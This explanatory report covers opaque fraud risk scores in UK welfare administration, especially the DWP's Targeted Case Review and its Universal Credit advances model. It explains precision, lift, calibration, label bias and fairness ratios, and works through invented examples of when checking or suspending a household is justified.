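# Opaque fraud risk scores in welfare: how officers can weigh them and how they can be explained and challenged

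## How a fraud risk list reaches a welfare officer

Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who meet legal conditions, such as having a low income, having a disability or caring for children. Some payments are wrong, for example because a claimant lied about her savings or forgot to report a new job, or because an official typed in the wrong figure. Agencies do not have the staff to check every claim, so many now use a statistical model to help choose which ones to check. The model gives each claim or household a risk score, a number that should rise with the chance of fraud or error. Officers then receive the cases with the highest scores, often with no explanation of why a particular household was selected. Officials in several countries have built or tested such systems, including Amsterdam's Smart Check for welfare applications and tools for food assistance in the United States.

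In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and uses several methods to decide which claims its staff should look at.

### Fraud, claimant error and agency error

Fraud is a deliberate false statement or omission to obtain benefit. Error is a mistake made without that intent, by either the claimant or the agency. The UK National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the DWP's estimates of what it overpaid in 2025-26: £6.8 billion through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimant error and £1.1 billion through official error, meaning mistakes by the agency. The department classes an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and it suspects intent. It does not require a conviction.

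Whether a mistake is the claimant's or the agency's is also open to dispute. When a claimant does not properly declare income from another benefit, the DWP sometimes records a claimant error, although it has records of the benefits it pays her. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018-19 and would call it official error. The DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because nobody took such income into account.

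Official error also left claimants underpaid by £1.2 billion that year, and they missed a further £3.7 billion through their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their payment. A model trained only on overpayments cannot detect either problem.

### From records to a flag

Suppose a self-employed cleaner claims Universal Credit. The process starts with records of her declared earnings, rent, savings, age, and the dates on which she reported changes. The department can add records from other organisations. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) pieced together the department's methods from 51 freedom of information requests. They found data-sharing agreements with other public agencies, banks, and a credit reference agency that helps identify undeclared partners. No welfare officer acts at this point, and an officer who later opens the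 case may be unable to tell which records put it on the risk list.

Staff can turn the records into a list in several ways. Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person and picks out disagreements, such as when the cleaner declares no savings but a bank reports some. A fixed rule is a condition staff write in advance, such as a self-employed claimant reporting identical earnings for twelve months. To build a learned model, analysts give a computer program many past claims with known outcomes. The program, rather than staff, works out which combinations of details went along with the bad outcomes, and it scores new claims accordingly. A mismatch or a rule gives the officer a specific question to ask the claimant, such as what the undeclared account is, while a score of 0.8 does not.

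The DWP uses all of these, and different teams use different ones. Currie and Spring found that, as of 2023, the department's Risk Review Team used data matching but no modelling on claims already in payment. The department had by then, or has since, developed at least five models that score claims. One was in live use, on requests for Universal Credit advances (early payments to new claimants). The others were still pilots, for detecting such things as undeclared partners, capital and self-employed earnings.

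The "known outcomes" in a learned model are called labels. They are the past outcomes the model learns to predict, so they determine what the score measures. Analysts choose the label, usually from whatever the agency has on file. Possible labels include "a caseworker confirmed fraud", "payment refused" and "overpayment found". If the label is "overpayment found", a high score cannot distinguish a cleaner who hid her income from one whose income an official recorded wrongly. The label also reflects the habits and mistakes of the officers who produced it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* rests partly on data that agents type in by hand, and the department gives them training and guidance to limit input errors.

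Once the model has scored the cleaner's claim, managers have to decide which scores are high enough for review. They can set a threshold and send every claim above it to an officer, or rank all the claims and take as many from the top as the staff can handle. Either way, her claim is flagged. Suppose the team can review 500 claims a week and hers ranks 480th. She is flagged, but in a week when several officers are on leave she would not have been, even with an identical claim. A false positive is a flagged case in which nothing is wrong, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which something is wrong. If managers lower the cut-off to flag more claims, they get fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it has the opposite effect.

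### From a flag to a decision

An agency can do three things with a claim on the list. It can select the claim for a review, in which someone checks whether the payments are right. It can refer the claim for a fraud investigation, which means someone suspects deliberate dishonesty and may seek a penalty or prosecution. Or it can make a decision on entitlement, which means changing, stopping or refusing the benefit.

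In the UK, most reviews happen under Targeted Case Review, a programme the DWP began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that it had grown to about 6,000 agents in 2024-25, who completed 924,000 reviews that year. The government has since extended the programme to 2031 and added similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* tells claimants that a claim "at risk of being incorrect" may be paying them too much or too little, or may involve fraud.

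If the department selects the cleaner's claim, an agent previews it, checks whether she has complex needs, and sends a message to her online account asking for evidence within two weeks. If she misses the deadline, the department can suspend her payments before anyone has found anything wrong. The agent reads what she sends, interviews her by telephone, and then closes the review or arranges a correction. An agent who suspects fraud refers the claim to the counter-fraud team. In January 2025, about 2,600 of the agents worked for a contractor, TP. They had no authority to decide on entitlement and handed such cases to DWP staff, so the person who questions the cleaner may not be the one who decides her entitlement.

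Officers vary in how much they can see of the model's role, and an agency may restrict this on purpose. With the advances model, caseworkers receive each claim without its score, mixed with cases from a control group, and do not know whether the model selected it. The department presents this as a protection against human bias. Because officers cannot defer to a score they never see, it should also limit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

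Targeted Case Review also gives a first look at how well a list performs. The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is wrong, and the precision of the flags is the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong. Precision divided by the base rate is the lift, or how many times better than random selection the flags are. In 2024-25 agents found something wrong in 20% of the claims they reviewed, against the 24% that the DWP had expected, so about 740,000 reviews found nothing. A random sample for the DWP's annual statistics had found mistakes in 24% of claims. Those figures give a lift of 0.83, which is worse than random selection. The DWP says the two figures are not comparable, because the random sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger sums. That objection is fair, but it leaves open what the lift would be if both exercises counted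 the same thing. The programme did better than planned on the DWP's main measure, money saved. It had saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, against £525 million expected, at a cost of around £358 million.

If a DWP official decides that the cleaner was paid too much, the department demands the money back and may add a penalty or start a prosecution, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). People who did nothing wrong can also have to repay. The poverty charity Turn2us (2025) objects that claimants have to repay the department's mistakes out of very low incomes. The department has cancelled almost 200 non-criminal fines that it issued between 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026).

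The decision should come with reasons, meaning the facts and rules it rests on, and the cleaner can dispute these. She can ask the department to reconsider the decision and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal looks at whether she was entitled to the money. How her claim came to be on a list is a separate matter, and she can win her appeal without ever learning it. Appeals correct many decisions, and *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, took their high success rate as a sign that the department often refuses people benefits they are entitled to. Wrongful exclusion means refusing, suspending or removing an entitled household's benefit.

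Complaints about how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) behaved go to the Independent Case Examiner. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old claimant in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. A review that began in August 2024 looked at her income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat, and ended in a demand for nearly £2,000. During this time, the DWP heard that the distress had led her to attempt suicide. The Examiner later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges, and ordered it to apologise and pay her £250. By then the DWP had opened another review less than three months after the first, although it is supposed to wait six months. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another in November before telling her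 that there would be no more.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one does not show what selected her. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review. They concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Twenty-two interviews are enough to identify what can go wrong, but not to estimate how common it is among a million reviews.

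### The British statements of October and November 2026

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age and disability. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November its permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, described a limited live test of a model that helps to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department as saying that staff will still make all the decisions.

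Both statements can be true because they concern different steps in the process. The model being tested helps to select claims for review. An agent then examines each claim and refers it to the counter-fraud team only if they suspect fraud, so the model does not refer claims to investigators directly. The advances model also fits the October wording because it sends requests to a caseworker. The DWP consistently distinguishes reviews from fraud investigations, both in its *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* and in its October reply, which lists Targeted Case Review as a check on accuracy, separately from its extra counter-fraud staff.

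The distinction is real, since a review accuses nobody and may end with the claimant getting more money. But the October reply covers only claims that go to investigators "directly". A claim that a model picks can still reach them one step later, and the reply gives no way to count how many do. Even if a claim never reaches an investigator, selection alone brings the demand for evidence, the two-week deadline and the risk of suspension. An MP who wanted to know how far models shape these checks would have done better to ask how many claims a model had selected for any kind of review by staff.

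### Three sources of opacity

A risk score can be opaque for different reasons. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. Addressing one of these does little to address the others.

Secrecy means that somebody could tell the cleaner why her claim was selected but chooses not to. The DWP fully answered only seven of the 51 information requests that Currie and Spring collected, and partly answered 24. Most of its full or partial refusals relied on a law enforcement exemption, on the ground that fraudsters could use the details to get round the checks. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objects in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department withheld even the names of coding languages, and that people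 under review receive demands for documents with minimal explanation. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which can be made in confidence to a suitable body where the worry about fraudsters is sound. The DWP did this in June 2025, when it privately briefed members of the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, on a fairness assessment. Such disclosure lets somebody check the system but gives the cleaner no information about her own claim.

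Even if the DWP published a model's code and test results, neither the cleaner nor most officers would have the technical knowledge to use them. They would need plain descriptions, training, or an adviser who can read such material for them. They would also need consistent terms. The documents that Currie and Spring read often use "data matching", "machine learning", "risk modelling" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably and without defining them, which makes it hard even to ask the right question.

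A model's complexity can make it opaque even to experts with full access. A learned model may combine hundreds of details in ways that depend on one another, so its own developers cannot say in a sentence why one claim scored higher than another. More openness and better staff training do not remove this problem. The agency has to build a simpler model, use methods that approximate the reasons for a score, or test how the model behaves over many cases.

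The change the DWP is now testing moves Targeted Case Review from one of these problems towards another. In 2025 the National Audit Office found that the department picked claims for review by simple business rules or at random. When a simple rule selects a claim, the claimant lacks an explanation only because nobody has told her the rule, and the department could do so in one sentence of its first message. If a learned model selects the claim, the department may have no rule that it can state this way.

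## What a high score says about one household

An officer who opens a flagged case needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong with it. She can't judge this from the flag alone, because it also depends on how common irregularities are among all the households scored. In many benefit programmes serious irregularities are rare, so most of the households a model flags can have nothing wrong even when the model does much better than chance.

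### A worked example

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 households, and 300 of them (3%) have a serious irregularity, such as an undeclared job. A risk model flags 500 households with a lift of 3, meaning serious irregularities are three times as common among flagged households as among all households. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the base rate times the lift, or 3% × 3 = 9%. So 45 of the 500 flags are correct and 455 are wrong. The model misses the other 255 households with serious irregularities.

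| | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 455 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 255 | 9,245 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model helps the agency because officers who check 500 households from its list will find about 45 irregularities, compared with about 15 if they choose households at random. But for any one household, a flag only raises the chance of an irregularity from 3% to 9%. An officer who assumes that flagged households are cheating will be wrong about ten times for every time she is right. A missing flag is even weaker evidence, since 2.7% of unflagged households have irregularities, compared with 3% of all households.

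Only 9% of the households this model flags are irregular. It wrongly flags 455 of the 9,700 households that are in order, or 4.7%, and because these households far outnumber irregular ones, the errors make up most of the list. The agency could truthfully say that the model leaves 95% of honest households alone, but an officer might take this to mean that a flagged household is 95% likely to be irregular. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, because the model classifies 92.9% of households correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would score 97%.

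The model's precision also depends on how common irregularities are in a programme. Suppose it still flags 15% of irregular households and 4.7% of the others when used in another programme. Its precision would be about 44% if 20% of households there were irregular, but only about 3% if 1% were.

So the officer needs the right base rate, and there are several official figures to choose from. In its October 2026 answer, recorded by UK Parliament, the DWP put benefit fraud at 2.2%. That is £6.8 billion of fraud in about £311 billion of spending, nearly half of which goes on the State Pension, where fraud and error are rare. The National Audit Office puts the figure at 4.2% without the State Pension and 6.8% for Universal Credit alone. These percentages are all shares of money. In the random sample described earlier, 24% of Universal Credit claims contained a mistake of some kind, though many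 of the mistakes were small. An officer checking for serious fraud in one type of claim may need a different figure from any of these.

### Rank, score and probability

A household's score depends only on its own details, but its rank also depends on the other households in the list. A household could move from 480th place to 300th in a week with no change in its own circumstances, because claims with higher scores had left the queue. Neither the score nor the rank is necessarily the probability that something is wrong, even when the score lies between 0 and 1.

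Officers can read a score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with a given score, the share with the predicted outcome matches the score. If officers check 1,000 claims that scored 0.8 and find about 800 irregular, the model is calibrated at that score. Lift does not measure calibration. If every score from a calibrated model were halved, the households would stay in the same order and the agency would flag the same 500 with the same lift, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

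Ordinary modelling practice can also make scores too high. Because irregular cases are rare, analysts often train a model on equal numbers of irregular and sound cases, so that it has enough of both to learn from. In such a training set, a score of 0.8 means four irregular cases for every sound one. The invented population, though, has only 3 irregular households for every 97 sound ones. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by 3/97 gives odds of about 0.12 to 1, or a probability of 11%. Analysts can make this correction in one line of code, but an officer who sees only "0.8" cannot tell whether they did.

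The 9% precision is an average for the whole list, and the chance that a flag is correct varies with a household's rank. If the model ranks well, the irregular households will cluster near the top. Suppose the first 100 households include 20 of the 45 irregular ones and the remaining 400 include 25. Precision is then 20% in the first group and about 6% in the second, which includes the household in 480th place.

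Even a calibrated score describes a group of households. A score of 0.09 means that about nine in every hundred households with that score have an irregularity, but it doesn't show which ones. No score can settle whether a particular household has an irregularity, though a single bank statement can.

### What the labels record

A calibrated score estimates the probability of whatever label the model was trained to predict. If that label is "payment refused", a score of 0.3 means that officers refused about 30% of similar claims in the past. The score predicts what officers will do, so it is only as good a guide to fraud as their past decisions were.

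Officers also made those decisions only in cases that somebody chose to examine. Suppose the 10,000 households are split between two districts, North and South, with 5,000 households and 150 irregularities each. Officers have checked 1,000 households in North and found 30 irregularities, and checked 200 in South and found 6, a rate of 3% in both. But if analysts treat every unchecked household as sound, they will count 30 irregularities among North's 5,000 households and only 6 among South's. A model trained on those counts will rate a household in North as five times as risky as one in South, only because officers checked five times as many households in North.

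Analysts can avoid this mistake by training only on checked cases, but that works fully only if officers chose those cases at random. More often, officers followed tips, rules or hunches, so the model learns from an unusual set of households and has little data about the rest.

Once the model is running, the problem can reinforce itself. High scores lead to more officers being sent to North, they find more irregularities there because they look more, and the next version of the model is trained on the results. The National Audit Office reports that the DWP feeds review outcomes back into its model for Universal Credit advances, so the department has to keep reassessing the model's fairness. The department also checks a random sample of unflagged cases, which weakens the loop by providing labels for households that the model would not have selected for review.

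Labels may also combine fraud and error. The National Audit Office describes the advances score as the probability that a request "may contain fraud or error", but the department's own record of the model describes it as the probability that the advance is fraudulent. If 25 of the 45 correct flags in the invented example were honest mistakes, a flagged household would have a 4% chance of fraud and a 5% chance of error. An officer who took every correct flag for fraud would put the chance of fraud at 9%.

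### The Universal Credit advances model

The DWP's advances model is a good test of how far anyone can do these sums for a real system, because the department has published some of its results. Claimants must repay an advance, which can be no larger than their first estimated payment of Universal Credit. The department used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying one. After it opened online applications, fraudsters made an estimated 100,000 false claims in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The model, in use since May 2022, is one of several controls the department introduced in response.

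DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a binary classifier, a model that sorts requests for advances into high risk and not high risk. Analysts trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit computer system sends the model details of the claim, and the model returns a probability of fraud. The record describes the input only as "real-time UC claim data", and the department withheld the model's architecture and the details of its training data. According to the National Audit Office, age is the only protected characteristic the model uses, and it is included because it can affect the size of the advance.

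If the score is above the threshold, the department holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request without seeing the score. Half of the flagged claimants whose requests were approved waited at most a day longer than people whose requests were approved automatically.

The model has saved little money. The department estimates that it saved £4.4 million between 2022-23 and 2024-25. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to the committee, the permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, put the savings at under £5.0 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that the model flagged and staff rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejection, not far from the average advance of about £570. Big Brother Watch counts almost a million requests scored each year, so staff rejected roughly one in 400 scored requests after a flag.

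People disagree about whether this justifies the model. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), Trendall reported that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small savings raise questions about proportionality. The department cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analytics. It replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, and that people always make the final decision. It also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud. But Schofield attributes the larger reduction to "overall control improvements". The department's estimates for the years either side of the model's launch, £20 million to £85 million for 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024-25, are also too wide to show how much of that reduction came after the launch. The model may have deterred some fraudsters,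 but nobody has quantified this.

None of these figures gives the model's precision. Calculating it requires the number of requests the model flagged, and the department withholds the scale of the model's use. The 7,000 rejections would be half of the flagged requests if staff reviewed 14,000, but only a tenth if they reviewed 70,000.

### When the department counts a referral as correct

DWP published its main performance figures in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The department counts a referral as correct when the model rates a request as high risk and an official then refuses to pay. Elsewhere in the assessment, it describes the same cases as "confirmed to be fraudulent".

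A refusal is weaker evidence of fraud than that phrase suggests. A referral counts as correct if the caseworker turned down an honest claimant because she could not find a document, and as incorrect if a fraudster's forged payslip convinced the caseworker. A refused claimant may ask for another advance, and her claim for Universal Credit itself goes ahead separately, so she could receive both while the original referral still counted as correct.

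If officers wrongly refuse flagged and unflagged honest households at the same rate, the flags look more accurate than they are and the model looks less useful. Suppose that in the invented example officers refuse every irregular household they check and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. Among the 500 flagged households they refuse 45 irregular and about 23 honest ones, so recorded precision is 13.6% when the true figure is 9%. Among 500 random households they refuse 15 irregular and about 24 honest ones, a rate of 7.8%. The recorded lift is therefore 13.6 divided by 7.8, or about 1.7, when the true lift is 3.

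On this reasoning, the department's lift figure could be too low. It could also be too high. If the model tends to flag honest people who struggle to produce documents, officers would wrongly refuse a larger share of flagged requests than of other requests. The department would have to re-examine a sample of refusals to estimate how many were mistaken.

### The 2.9-fold advantage

The department reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than a control sample at identifying fraudulent advances, a figure it usually rounds to three. It calculated this by dividing the share of high-risk requests that officers refused by the share of control requests they refused. The control sample combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

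The natural reading of those words is that half of the control sample was high risk and half low risk. On that reading, a figure of 2.9 is impossible, apart from chance differences between samples. Call the refusal rate *H* for high-risk requests and *L* for low-risk ones. The rate in a half-and-half sample is (*H* + *L*) / 2, so the ratio is

*H* ÷ [(*H* + *L*) / 2] = 2*H* / (*H* + *L*).

The ratio cannot exceed 2, because half of the control group consists of the cases that the model picked out. It would reach 2 only if officers refused no low-risk requests, making *L* zero.

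Two explanations would make the ratio a true lift. "Equal proportions" may mean equal sampling rates, such as one in every hundred requests from both the high-risk and low-risk groups, which would give the control sample the same mix as requests in general. Or the department may have drawn equal numbers from each group and then weighted the results to restore the real mix. The DWP published neither the sampling rates nor any weights in the assessment. The transparency record adds only that the sample was "stratified", meaning that staff drew it separately from each risk group, which fits either explanation.

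In the invented example, 9% of flagged households and about 2.7% of unflagged households are irregular. The flagged households are therefore 3 times as likely to be irregular as a sample with the real mix of flagged and unflagged households, but only about 1.5 times as likely as a sample split evenly between the two, even though the list of flagged households is the same. The department could settle the question by publishing how many requests from each group were in the sample and how many were refused.

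Even if the 2.9 is a true lift, nobody can work out how often a flag is right without a base rate, and the department has not measured one. Schofield explained that the department has no formal programme of random checks to establish what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, and that it infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics.

Those estimates give a rough ceiling on precision. The department put fraud and error in advances in 2024-25 at no more than £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 7.5% by value. If the share of requests is similar, the precision is at most 7.5% × 2.9, or about 22%, and nearly four in five flagged requests would be sound. At £30 million, the middle of the range, the precision would be about 11%, close to that of the invented list. These are guesses from thin data, and they would be too low if fraudulent requests are typically smaller than honest ones.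 But they don't justify treating a flag on an advance as a sign of probable fraud.

### What a flag means for different groups

Precision can also differ widely between groups of people on the list, which a single figure for the whole list doesn't show. In its fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, the DWP compared how likely the model was to refer requests from different groups of claimants, and how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that an officer refused payment. On each measure, a ratio of 1 means that a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

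| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
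| Claimants reporting an illness | Claimants reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most striking ratio, 49.24 for people over 65, deserves the least weight because they can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the requests analysed.

The ratios for claimants aged 55 to 65 are more informative. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, and officers refuse half of those. It would then refer 56 of every 1,000 requests from the older group, of which officers would refuse about 16 and approve about 40, compared with 10 approved in the younger group. Older claimants would face four times as many fruitless checks per request, and officers would refuse 29% of their flagged requests instead of 50%. The department published the ratios but not the actual rates, so the 20 and the 50% are invented.

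By contrast, officers refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. The ratio was 0.97, where 1 would mean equal rates, and the difference could be chance. An officer therefore has no reason to treat a flag on a non-UK national's request as stronger or weaker evidence than a flag on a UK national's. But the model was more than twice as likely to flag non-UK nationals, so a larger share of them had to find extra evidence for requests that officers then approved. Whether this is fair can depend on the measure of fairness used.

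The department's test measures whether the two ratios are consistent, not how strong a flag is as evidence. The department rated the result for couples as "good" because both ratios were below 1. But flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. If half the flags on single claimants were right, only 12% of those on couples would be. An officer should therefore give a flag on a couple's request much less weight than one on a single claimant's.

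These gaps could have several causes. The DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request may resemble honest requests from a particular group, which means a high ratio does not show that the group commits more fraud. The department also had too few answers to its voluntary equality questions to analyse any protected characteristic except age, and it could not examine how characteristics combine. Some of the age gap may therefore reflect something else that older claimants have in common.

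The tables do not prove that the scores are miscalibrated for older people either. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and flagged older claimants mostly score just above it while flagged younger ones score around 0.6. Flags on older claimants would then be right less often, even if every score were a correct probability. To find out whether the scores are miscalibrated, the department would have to compare them with outcomes separately for each age group.

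In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the department showed the IMA classified information, and the IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That finding is compatible with the ratio of 2.27. If a short address history raised the score, for example, the model would flag recent arrivals more often even with no record of their nationality. The IMA also concluded that the Europeans it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. This cannot be checked against the published ratio, which covers all non-UK nationals together.

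Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had also found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In July 2025 the department conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it and measure the gaps again. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would come in an "effectiveness assessment" that year. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about such an assessment on 10 July, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. The ratios in the table predate the promised retraining, so they may no longer hold for an officer handling an advance today.

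## Weighing wrongful exclusion against missed misuse

An officer who knows that a flag means a 9% chance of a serious irregularity still has to decide whether to ignore it, check the household, or stop its payments while she checks. She could wrongly cut off a household that is entitled to its benefit or let the agency go on paying one that is not. How much she should risk each mistake depends on how much harm it would do.

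A wrongly excluded family bears most of the harm itself, and immediately. The agency can pay the missing benefit later, but that won't undo an eviction. Taxpayers share the cost of missed misuse, and the agency can often reclaim the money, though not from a thief who claimed in somebody else's name. Both mistakes are hard to see. Nobody complains about a successful fraud, so agencies have to estimate the total from random samples. An excluded family knows what has happened, but its case may look like a saving in the agency's accounts.

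Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that agencies are pushed towards stricter systems because they can count money saved and violations found within a budget year, while it is much harder to show that a crisis was prevented. For Dedyaev, the most important question is who bears the consequences of the algorithm's errors. Los Angeles County uses a model to choose people for help that might keep them from becoming homeless. A false positive there means the county gives some unneeded help, whereas a false positive on a fraud list harms the household.

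### When to check

Let *p* be the chance that a household has an irregularity, and *G* the gain from finding it. A check costs the agency *c* in staff time. It also puts a burden *b* on an eligible household, which has to find documents, perhaps miss work, and worry about the result. The agency pays *c* whatever it finds, and with probability 1 − *p* an eligible household bears *b* for nothing. A check is therefore worthwhile if

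*p* × *G* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose *G* is £2,000, *c* is £60 and *b* is £40. These values are invented, like the 10,000 households in the earlier example. For a flagged household, the expected gain is 0.09 × £2,000 = £180 and the expected cost is £60 + 0.91 × £40 = £96.40, so the officer should check it. For a household chosen at random, the expected gain is £60 and the expected cost is £98.80, so she should not.

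| Household | Chance of irregularity | Expected gain | Expected cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top 100 | 20% | £400 | £92.00 | Yes |
| Anywhere on the list of 500 | 9% | £180 | £96.40 | Yes |
| Ranked 101 to 500 | 6.25% | £125 | £97.50 | Yes |
| Chosen at random | 3% | £60 | £98.80 | No |
| Not flagged | 2.7% | £54 | £98.90 | No |

The two sides are equal when *p* is (*c* + *b*) / (*G* + *b*), or about 4.9%. An agency could set its threshold there instead of flagging as many households as its staff have time for.

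The rule leaves out the burden on households that do have an irregularity, which is hard to defend when the agency made the mistake. It also gives too little weight to random checks, which an agency needs to estimate its base rate and obtain labels. *G* should also include the gain to a family when a check finds that the agency has been underpaying it.

### When to suspend before checking

If the officer is going to check anyway, she only has to weigh what an early suspension would add. When the household is irregular, suspension prevents a loss *B*, the money that the agency would have paid out before the check ended and could not get back. When the household is eligible, suspension causes a harm *H*, such as rent arrears, expensive borrowing or going without food. Suspension is justified only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to

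*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

*B* is usually much smaller than *G*, because it covers only the weeks until the check is finished. If *H* is £1,500 and *B* is £300, then *p* must be above 1,500 / 1,800, or 0.83. Suspending on a flag with a 9% chance of being right would prevent an expected loss of £27 and cause an expected harm of £1,365. Even the top 100 households, at 20%, are far below the threshold.

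A missed deadline for evidence allows the DWP to suspend payments, but it raises the chance of an irregularity less than an officer might think. Suppose 40% of irregular households miss the deadline, and 10% of eligible ones do, because they are ill or haven't seen the message. If a flagged household misses the deadline, the chance of an irregularity rises from 9% to about 28%. That is a good reason to telephone, but the chance is still well below 83%.

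A short delay, such as the DWP's hold on flagged Universal Credit advances, can pass the test when a suspension fails it. Suppose a one-day wait does £20 of harm to an honest claimant, and a fraudster would otherwise keep an entire average advance of about £570. The hold is then justified if *p* is above 20 / 590, or 3.4%. But half of the flagged claimants whose requests staff approved waited more than a day, and someone with no money for food suffers more with each extra day.

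### Is wrongful exclusion the worse mistake?

The values above assume that suspending an eligible household does five times as much harm as paying an irregular one for a few more weeks. Critics of fraud scoring generally favor roughly this weighting. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, wants American agencies to replace a "fraud-first" presumption with one that puts support first. Some of the premises for treating wrongful exclusion as the worse mistake are stronger than others.

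The strongest reason to give wrongful exclusion more weight than missed misuse is that a given sum matters more to a poor family than to the state. Losing £300 may leave a family unable to pay its rent but has almost no effect on a government's budget. A defender of strict enforcement can reply that the government's losses add up, and that money lost to misuse could have gone to others in need. This last point is true where a benefit has a fixed budget. Where the law entitles everyone who qualifies, a saving reaches other poor families only if the government chooses to spend it on them.

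An agency can also usually recover an overpayment more easily than a family can recover from an eviction. Organised fraud is the main exception. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Criminal groups bought stolen identities and used bots to claim in several states at once. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, adds that one temporary pandemic programme had an improper payment rate of 36%, and that this figure understated taxpayers' losses.

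Losses like these lower the suspension threshold, which would drop from 83% to 9% if *B* were £15,000 instead of £300. But gangs tend to leave evidence, such as fifty claims paid into one bank account, that is better than a household's risk score. The existence of gangs justifies strong identity checks and quick action on that sort of evidence, but it does little to justify suspending a mother of three whose reported earnings look unusual.

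Another premise, a moral one, is that an agency itself wrongs an entitled family when it cuts them off, whereas someone else has done the wrong when it misses a fraud. People who judge policies only by their results will reject this distinction. The agency also has a duty not to overpay. The National Audit Office classes underpayments caused by official error and overpayments as irregular, because neither matches what Parliament intended. So the moral premise adds some weight to the family's side, but it can't settle the matter alone.

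Defenders of enforcement also argue that visible misuse weakens public support for benefits, which hurts every claimant. This is plausible, and governments do use fraud scandals to justify cuts. According to Gilman, the Trump administration responded to a large fraud in Minnesota by freezing childcare and welfare funding in states unconnected to it. But Gilman also argues that politicians have long exaggerated fraud by claimants, and that this has damaged support for benefits too. The argument therefore supports reporting fraud accurately as much as it supports looking for more of it.

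The best reply in defence of risk scoring is that checking without a score also burdens eligible people. To find the 45 irregular households on the invented list by random selection, officers would have to check about 1,500 households, including 1,455 eligible ones instead of 455. This difference counts in the model's favour if the agency would otherwise have done the random checks.

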